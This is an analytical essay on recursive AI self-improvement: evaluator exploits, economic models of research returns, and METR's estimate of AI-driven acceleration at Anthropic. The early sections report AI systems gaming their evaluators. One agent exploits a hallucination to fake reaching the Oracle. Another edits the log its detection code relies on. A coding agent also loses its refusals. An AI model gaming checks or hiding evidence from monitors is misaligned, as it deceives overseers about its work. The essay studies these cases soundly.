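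Sceptics can reply, with good reason, that these are ordinary bugs in the evaluator, which people can find and fix as they do in other software. The StarCraft researchers changed the boundary, the ACES researchers hid the comments, and Sakana tightened its checks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised benchmark for AI-written kernels, lists common tricks, such as writing a fast kernel and never using it, and makes the tests harder to game. If evaluators keep improving, exploits might become rarer even as AI becomes more capable.

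One problem with the reply is that people fixed these bugs only after a system had exploited them. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away forever, because the playing area had no edge. The researchers added walls. Later the agents learned to exploit faults in the physics simulation, riding on top of boxes and pushing ramps out through the walls. Each fix was good, but it dealt only with the exploit the researchers had seen.

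Designers can also find it hard to predict where the next fault will be. In 2002, two researchers used an automated search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. The search instead produced a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only two-thousandths of a second, and over that time the amplified signal looked steady. Even a designer who had carefully checked the scoring formula might not have considered that the circuit could pick up signals from other computers in the room.

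The case most relevant to more capable systems comes from NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An agent guided by a language model's assessments of progress had a 40% success rate, far higher than earlier methods. The researchers then found that it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes nearby monsters look like other characters, and when one looked like the Oracle, the program counted the task as complete. The researchers suspected that this agent found the exploit, which earlier agents had missed, because it explored the game more effectively.

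If they were right, an evaluator that has held up against weak systems may still fail against stronger ones. But this is one case with a speculative explanation, and greater ability can also make a system less likely to exploit a flaw. When OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, one version learned a trick that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. It got the reward for a crafting table but had no actual table to make better tools with, so it couldn't progress. Another version, which had practised the opening minutes of human games, avoided this problem. It could already make the real items, and these led to larger rewards later.

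Exploits are therefore less attractive when the agent can do the real task and the evaluator rewards results that depend on having done it. This is encouraging for well-measured tasks, but it helps less where people can't tell good work from bad, as may often happen with research beyond their understanding. The loss of safe behaviour doesn't fit the bug theory well either, since the coding tests in those experiments could have worked perfectly and still missed it because they didn't measure refusals. People can add a safety test, but only for properties they have thought to measure.

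### What has caught these problems

Held-out tests, which aren't used to choose between versions, can catch exploits that work on only one benchmark. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a training run in which the company's model gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, reaching about 64%. That score would have topped the leaderboard, above larger and more mature models. The model's results on other benchmarks hadn't risen similarly, so the staff suspected an exploit and soon found one. The model was not rewriting itself, but the same comparison would work for an agent that does.

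In the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the agents improved on benchmarks that had played no part in their selection. Zhang and colleagues argue that this points to general skill rather than an exploit, and they seem right about most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. But a held-out coding test can't detect a loss of safe behaviour, or an exploit that also works on that test.

A record of which version came from which, and what changed, helps people find the cause of a problem once they suspect one. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such a record, and in the hallucination experiment it led straight to the edit that removed the markers. In the main runs, Zhang and colleagues monitored the agents and their code changes and found no harmful or malicious behaviour. This is useful evidence about the edits, but weaker evidence about how the finished agents would respond to harmful requests.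 Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less likely to refuse such requests after working on the same benchmark.

Human review can catch the widest range of problems, because a person can notice one that nobody wrote a test for. Lenat noticed a suspicious number, the StarCraft researchers watched the battles, and an outsider read Sakana's kernels. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* reports Schmidhuber's view that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user judging the results and removing unproductive heuristics. But review takes time. *CodeScientist* had only 19 results to review, yet it still describes faster checking as essential if such systems are to grow. A system that makes thousands of changes a day would need far more human reviewers or automated ones, which could have exploitable faults of their own.

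Another option is to put the evaluator out of the agent's reach. Lenat did this with his protected code, and Zhang and colleagues suggest an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. This would prevent an agent from rewriting its own score, but it would not have stopped the agent that removed the markers. That agent's own program wrote the log that the detection code relied on, and the agent changed the log without touching the detection code.

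## Whether one improvement makes the next one easier

Even if the evaluator works and a system keeps only real improvements, its progress could speed up or fade out. A better system gets more research done in a day, but the easy gains usually come first, so each further gain takes more research. In Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds up its own code, the gains ran out after a few passes. For AI that builds its own successors, the outcome depends on whether research speeds up faster than further gains get harder to find.

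### A simple model of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure AI software by its efficiency. If a new method reaches the same level of capability with half the training compute, efficiency has doubled. Call this efficiency S, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The simplest assumption is that S grows as a power of E:

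S ∝ E^r

Doubling E then multiplies S by 2^r. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so assume that research output per month is proportional to S. The time each doubling takes follows in three steps:

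1. For S to double, E must grow to 2^(1/r) times its old value.
2. The next doubling starts from this larger E, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one.
3. S is twice as high throughout the next doubling, so the AI researchers supply effort twice as fast.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.25, each doubling needs 1.74 times as much work as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 1.35 times as long. The times in the table are based on a first doubling that takes a year.

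| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 21.7 months | 29.3 months | 53 years |

With r at 1.25, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real system could do that, so the model must break down at some point, though perhaps only after a great many doublings.

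Progress can accelerate even if the next improvement isn't easier. Even at 1.25, it is harder than the last and comes sooner only because the researchers have improved by more than the difficulty has increased. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also distinguishes between the work and the time an improvement takes, and cites economists who found that research effort had risen and research productivity had fallen across a range of industries.

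### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

Their paper also lists other estimates of how fast software improves. Dividing each by the same growth in effort gives very different values of r. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

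| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| The whole training process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| The whole training process | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth in effort is uncertain too. Staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three each year, but many of those people do no research. Outsiders don't know how much the companies spend on each input and have only rough estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024. If effort only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6.

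In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes 40% less time. The historical data therefore don't show whether the loop would speed up. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and AI researchers may run into diminishing returns at a different rate.

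### Experiments need computing power

So far the model has assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers have to test their ideas, and that takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research output F as a combination of compute for experiments, K, and the labour of human or AI researchers, L. In the simplest version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas:

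F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. If γ is 0.5 and K stays fixed, 100 times as much labour gives 10 times as much research. Each extra unit of labour adds less research than the last, but enough labour can raise research to any level.

The general version adds a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily labour can take the place of compute:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

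As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. When σ is below 1, adding labour raises research output only up to a limit, because the supply of chips eventually constrains it. The next table holds compute fixed and sets γ to 0.5.

| Increase in labour | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, σ = 0.8 | Output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.3 times | 2.0 times |
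| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 14 times | 2.0 times |
| No limit | No limit | 16 times | 2 times |

At a tenfold increase in labour, the first two models make nearly the same prediction, so it is hard to tell them apart using data from modest speed-ups. At a millionfold increase, one predicts an explosion and the other predicts a burst of progress that ends.

Even with a Cobb-Douglas production function, r must be higher for the loop to speed up. If doubling labour multiplies research output by only 2^α, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − α) times as long as the last. With r at 1.25 and α at 0.5, this is 1.23, so a loop that would otherwise speed up slows down. At that α, it would speed up only if r were above 2. Some writers include labour's reduced effect in r itself, so their values aren't directly comparable with those in the table of estimates.

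Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, from changes in their relative cost, but the results were inconclusive. One argument against a very low σ is that AI companies had perhaps a hundredth of today's compute three or four years ago. If extra researchers were useful even then, a very low σ implies that labour is now extremely scarce relative to compute, and that hiring alone could speed up research enormously. That seems implausible, although the experiments that matter may also need more compute now.

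### The case for a software intelligence explosion

In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that better software alone could sharply accelerate AI progress. Once AI can do all the research, every gain in efficiency lets the same chips do the work of more researchers. Progress then depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. Many estimates of r are near or above 1.

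In reply to the objection about compute, supporters argue that better software reduces the computation many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. They add that a better researcher chooses more informative experiments and stops hopeless ones early. Both replies are reasonable, but they are weaker for ideas that show their value only in a full-sized training run.

Another argument is that the simple model treats better AI as if it were just more AI. A few months into such a process, AI systems doing research might have ideas that no number of people working in parallel would have had, so counting them as extra staff could understate progress. But extra staff can also add less than their number suggests, because some steps have to wait for others. In a July 2026 report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that such limits could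 delay a runaway process even after AI automates research.

The stock of chips can also grow. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within AI companies, but they expect this loop to be slower than the software loop. It also depends on permission to build data centres, and local opposition stopped at least 20 such projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

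### Why the loop might stay weak

Some new methods help only when there is enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to a million changes nothing, because T is still 100. Doubling T to 200 then raises C to 40,000. In such a world, AI researchers could invent much better algorithms but be unable to use them until more chips arrived. The evidence for this concern is that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small scale. But researchers may have found methods that suit growing compute because they expected compute to grow. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't depend on more compute.

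AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two stages of ten hours each, and AI makes one of them 100 times faster. The run falls from 20 hours to 10.1, and further gains in the faster stage can save at most 0.1 hours. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's large improvement to the Gemini kernel cut total training time by only 1%.

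*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will be very productive until those are bare. The same pattern might appear in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that people had put in roughly 16 hours for each 1% gained, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version of the training code and a budget of up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. At the wage METR assumed, $10,000 would pay for enough human work to gain about 4%. This result is consistent with the models reaching only the low branches, but it doesn't show that later models will have the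 same limit.

Whitfill points out a related limit. If AI research includes necessary tasks that only people can do, those tasks will always hold it back. If they take up two months of a year-long project, the project can go only six times as fast, even if AI finishes everything else instantly. The limit disappears if AI learns to do those tasks too, so the argument is strong against an intelligence explosion from today's AI but weaker against one from AI that can do all of the research.

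The better hardware and exhaustive real-world testing that Peter Bentley says are needed could also limit how quickly doublings come, since better software doesn't make a real-world trial go faster. If training and testing each generation took at least three months, the doublings in the first table could never get shorter than that, and nothing would become infinite. Going from one doubling a year to four would still be a dramatic acceleration. Cost may be the tighter limit. According to Live Science, *The Last AI Built by Humans* accepts that self-improvement would be pointless if developing and testing each model cost more than the gains were worth.

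### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to model every part of AI research. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product is above 1:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software

The return to research is r, counting all inputs. The other two terms measure how much more research a more capable AI makes possible and how much more capable the AI becomes when its software improves. If the product of the three terms is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without growth in people or compute, for as long as the terms stay the same.

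They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling a model's training compute has raised its score by about seven points, and they assume that tripling software efficiency does the same. This gives 6.5 for the last term. With a return to research of 1, the middle term must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

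To estimate the actual gain per point, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it seems to be strengthening.

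The 9% is probably too high, since the paper describes the fourfold gain as an overestimate and staff productivity is only one part of research effort. It is also an average, and the latest points may be worth more than earlier ones. According to the paper, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The threshold is no more certain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is one of the estimates the paper lists, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. Choosing a different published estimate can therefore reverse the conclusion. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how more capable AI would affect the rate of algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

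The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and argues that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, the gap is less than twofold (9% versus 15%). Naam's larger gap would be easier to defend if the reported productivity gains turned out to be mostly illusory.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get rapidly better at tasks with a clear score, including optimizing its own training, but improve slowly at work that is hard to check. The software loop needs only the first kind of ability. A laboratory's benchmark scores could therefore rise faster and faster while the rest of the economy changed much less.

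### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, asked how much faster the company's researchers must be working for that to happen. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reached a rough answer of ten times, in three steps:

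1. Capability depends on training compute as well as software. If compute grows at the old rate and overall progress doubles, software must improve two to three times as fast.
2. Research depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour must keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, it might have to be ten times as productive.

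Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would not have the same effect, because people working in parallel get in each other's way.

The arithmetic of the first step is fairly secure. If software used to provide a share s of overall progress, it must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests a share of perhaps 60% to 80%, which gives 2.3 to 2.7 times. The doubling used in this calculation is less certain, because METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With a software share of 70%, labour at the second step would have to be only twice as fast if the figure were 1.3, but 15 times as fast if it were 3.

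The second step depends on which model is used. Suppose software must improve 2.5 times as fast, while compute for experiments keeps growing at its old rate.

| How labour and compute combine | Speed-up in labour needed |
|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, labour matters more (α = 0.7) | 3.7 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal importance (Cotra's assumption) | 6.3 times |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour matters less (α = 1/3) | 16 times |
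| Limited substitution (σ = 0.8) | 8.2 times |
| Limited substitution (σ = 0.5) | Impossible |

If the measured doubling is real, the bottleneck at Anthropic can't be as tight as the one in the last row, unless compute for experiments also grew faster than before.

The third step is the least precise, because the answer depends heavily on how long AI has sustained the faster pace. If research effort used to triple each year, the labour speed-up would have to be about 14 times after three months and 32 times after six. If effort used to double each year, the figures would be about 11 and 18. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, and it is better to treat it as a plausible order of magnitude than as a result of the model.

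She finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their gain from AI at about 12 times. But they may be thinking mainly of the tasks that AI speeds up most. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) applies a Cobb-Douglas production function to a researcher's time, divided between coding and everything else. If coding takes half of that time, and AI multiplies code output by 12 but helps with nothing else, the researcher is only about 3.5 times as productive.

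Cotra then argues that the speed-up could compound, since faster researchers build a better model sooner and that model speeds them up again. It could, but a doubling of progress doesn't show that it will. Suppose the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is 0.6. Each unit of progress from people and compute then leads to another 0.6 through better AI, which leads to 0.36 more, and so on:

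1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5

Software would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop, which is about what Cotra's first step requires. It would then stay at that pace. The paper's figure of 9% per point corresponds to a product of about 0.6, so its calibration and METR's measurement can both be right. Acceleration would sustain itself only if the product rose above 1.

### Whether newer evidence changes the inputs

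The newest evidence most directly concerns the middle term, how much more research a more capable AI makes possible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the twelvefold gain came from users of Anthropic's most capable internal model and was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Taken at face value, a twelvefold gain would reach the threshold of 15% per point if the internal model scored about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 already scored that far above it, and the internal model is more capable than Opus 4.8, so the average gain per point since February 2025 probably remains below the threshold. The latest step could be above it. A doubling in research effort would exceed 15% per point if the internal model were less than about four and a half points ahead of Mythos 5. If only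 labour doubled, and labour and compute mattered equally, the gap would have to be less than about two points.

The return to research may, however, be lower than the calibration assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the calibration's threefold rate. Unless software efficiency grows faster to match, the return falls below 1 and the threshold rises.

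In its November report, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. At least in the short run, this makes it less likely that compute will limit progress as tightly as some models assume. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment.

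Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Some of that evidence would be cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, compute is already the bottleneck. A more expensive test would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress.

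## How much AI already speeds up its own development

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right, because writing code is only part of research, and research is only part of what makes a model better. Most figures that AI companies publish describe the work AI does, and converting them into a pace of progress requires several assumptions.

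### From more code to better models

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged (accepted into the company's shared code) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share doesn't measure speed. If the total amount of code had stayed the same, the increase would mean only that people had stopped typing most of it.

The eightfold increase measures the volume of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned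 anyone to make them.

Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold increase still implies coding agents have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

A reader of his note pointed out a complication. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every finding needs a fixed amount of both code and other work. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce at most twice as many findings, and so twice as much code, by spending all their time on the other work. Since code output has risen eightfold, either researchers now use far more code for each finding or much of the extra code adds little.

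A large increase in code can become a modest increase in progress, as a rough calculation shows. It assumes that coding is half of a researcher's work, that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that better software provided 70% of past progress in capability. With Cobb-Douglas formulas, these assumptions make the gain shrink at each step from code to research labour, then to software progress, and then to capability.

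| What speeds up | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | Reported by Anthropic | 8 times |
| Output per researcher | √8 | 2.8 times |
| Software progress | √2.8 | 1.7 times |
| Overall progress in capability | 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.7 | 1.5 times |

The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with choosing and interpreting experiments, which would raise the result, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lower it. Cotra worked through similar steps in reverse to estimate that researchers must be working about ten times as fast.

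### Research that AI leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's findings, Rodriguez describes this as work that Claude does from start to finish while people supervise. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated the share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. It based these figures on ratings by its own models.

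Even if the ratings are right, they don't show that research became 26% faster, because people might have done some of that work just as quickly, and Claude probably took over the easier work first. The rise from February to August is better evidence that Claude can handle whole projects than that the company finishes more of them.

On 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both AI and its safety, The Indian Express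 reports.

### Asking the researchers

Researchers can also estimate how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was unclear what the question was or how long people spent answering it.

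The evidence for the later figure of twelve times is even weaker. It comes from informal polls in the company's Slack chat, where staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

METR's caution is understandable given its own 2025 trial, which IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to make them 24% faster and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

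The slowdown is out of date, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and later models are much better at coding. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. It shows that the polls can't establish how large the gain is, but not that a self-reported twelvefold gain is no gain at all.

### How METR measured the models' progress

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure how fast the models themselves were improving. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys. They also held about fifteen interviews. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased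 models.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the models' scores over time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. The plot included three models that had finished training between July and October 2026 and were better than any the public could use. Because Anthropic had never released them, METR could date them by the day they became available to most employees.

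The later slope was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and gave the later slope as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15 points a year.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Combining benchmarks requires assumptions about how difficult their problems are. For example, comparing a rise from 50% to 60% on one test with a rise from 95% to 97% on another requires deciding how much harder the last few problems are. These assumptions matter more as models approach full marks, which is happening on Anthropic's benchmarks.

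METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave an estimate of around two. Both can be true if only a few versions fall near the ends of the range, but how well the versions fit the data gives little reason to dismiss the low estimates.

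### A faster trend or a single jump

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and large runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump, he finds that progress since then has been only 1.4 times as fast.

The slopes dprkay gives illustrate his point. If the index rose 29 points in a year and 8 of those were a one-off jump, the other 21 would be 1.4 times the old yearly gain of 15. If the jump were only 4.5 points, the rest would be about 1.6 times the old gain. That is close to dprkay's own fit, which combines a jump at Mythos with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

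METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because compute can grow steadily over several years while a company still puts much more of it into one run. The three unreleased models provide a better reply. A single jump explains the public models' scores fairly well, but the unreleased models kept improving after it, which makes a lasting change of slope more likely. They provide less evidence than three separate points would, though, because two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models.

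METR's estimate of the speed-up was also lower, at 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, in which case its own scores could be the better guide to real progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that the analysis convinced him.

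Benchmark scores can also miss progress. METR points out that math scores haven't been improving much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. All of the index's benchmarks use well-specified tasks with gradable answers, and METR is uncertain how closely they track ability in messier work.

The public measurements alone therefore support anything from a slight acceleration to a threefold one, and a factor of 1.4 is about as defensible as 1.9. Most of the METR team settled on a factor of about two because of evidence the public can't see. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in reply to Ord, saying that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted.

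### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, and everything else alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times. If progress is actually only 1.4 times as fast, the same 80% share implies that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.3 times the old rate.

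Some of the evidence for this is public. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. Researchers also described a plausible way for AI to help. They used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they can give Claude ten ideas and see which work.

But the timing doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from other changes in the same months. METR thinks non-AI causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted, though the evidence for this claim is mostly redacted.

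A new training method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability had accelerated relative to a straight-line trend from 2023. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, seemed to be responsible. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This finding covers a longer period than METR's and doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up in October 2025, but it shows that the pace of progress has doubled before without AI doing most of the research.

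Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that anyone who doubts AI's contribution should conclude instead that each unit of research effort now brings larger gains. Either explanation would make a self-reinforcing loop more plausible, though he adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later. His argument overlooks hiring and extra compute for experiments, which could have increased research effort without help from AI.

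Even if the 80% figure is right, the acceleration so far comes from people doing research faster with AI's help. METR found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet produce major advances in the core parts of training a model, but some researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon. To build its successor autonomously, AI would have to do the parts of the work that people still do.

### What outsiders cannot check

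METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them. METR's table of withheld evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

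Without these, outsiders can't work out how METR reached 80%, judge whether its team weighed the competing explanations well, or use the data to estimate the returns parameter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR reached a conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable defence of withholding a research method, but it is less convincing for summary figures, such as the overall rate of algorithmic progress. Rivals might still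 infer from those figures which kind of work is producing results.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever. Investors might welcome news that the company's models are improving faster. But a high estimate was also awkward for Anthropic, because it had promised stronger safety measures if progress doubled, and its own public estimates had been lower than METR's.

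METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. It takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so its members were probably not trying to confirm what they already believed.

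### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
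- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold's wording affects the answer in two ways. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. The same progress would be a smaller multiple of the pace in the company's fastest earlier period. But the company can meet the threshold before progress has doubled, if it expects its next models to bring about that doubling.

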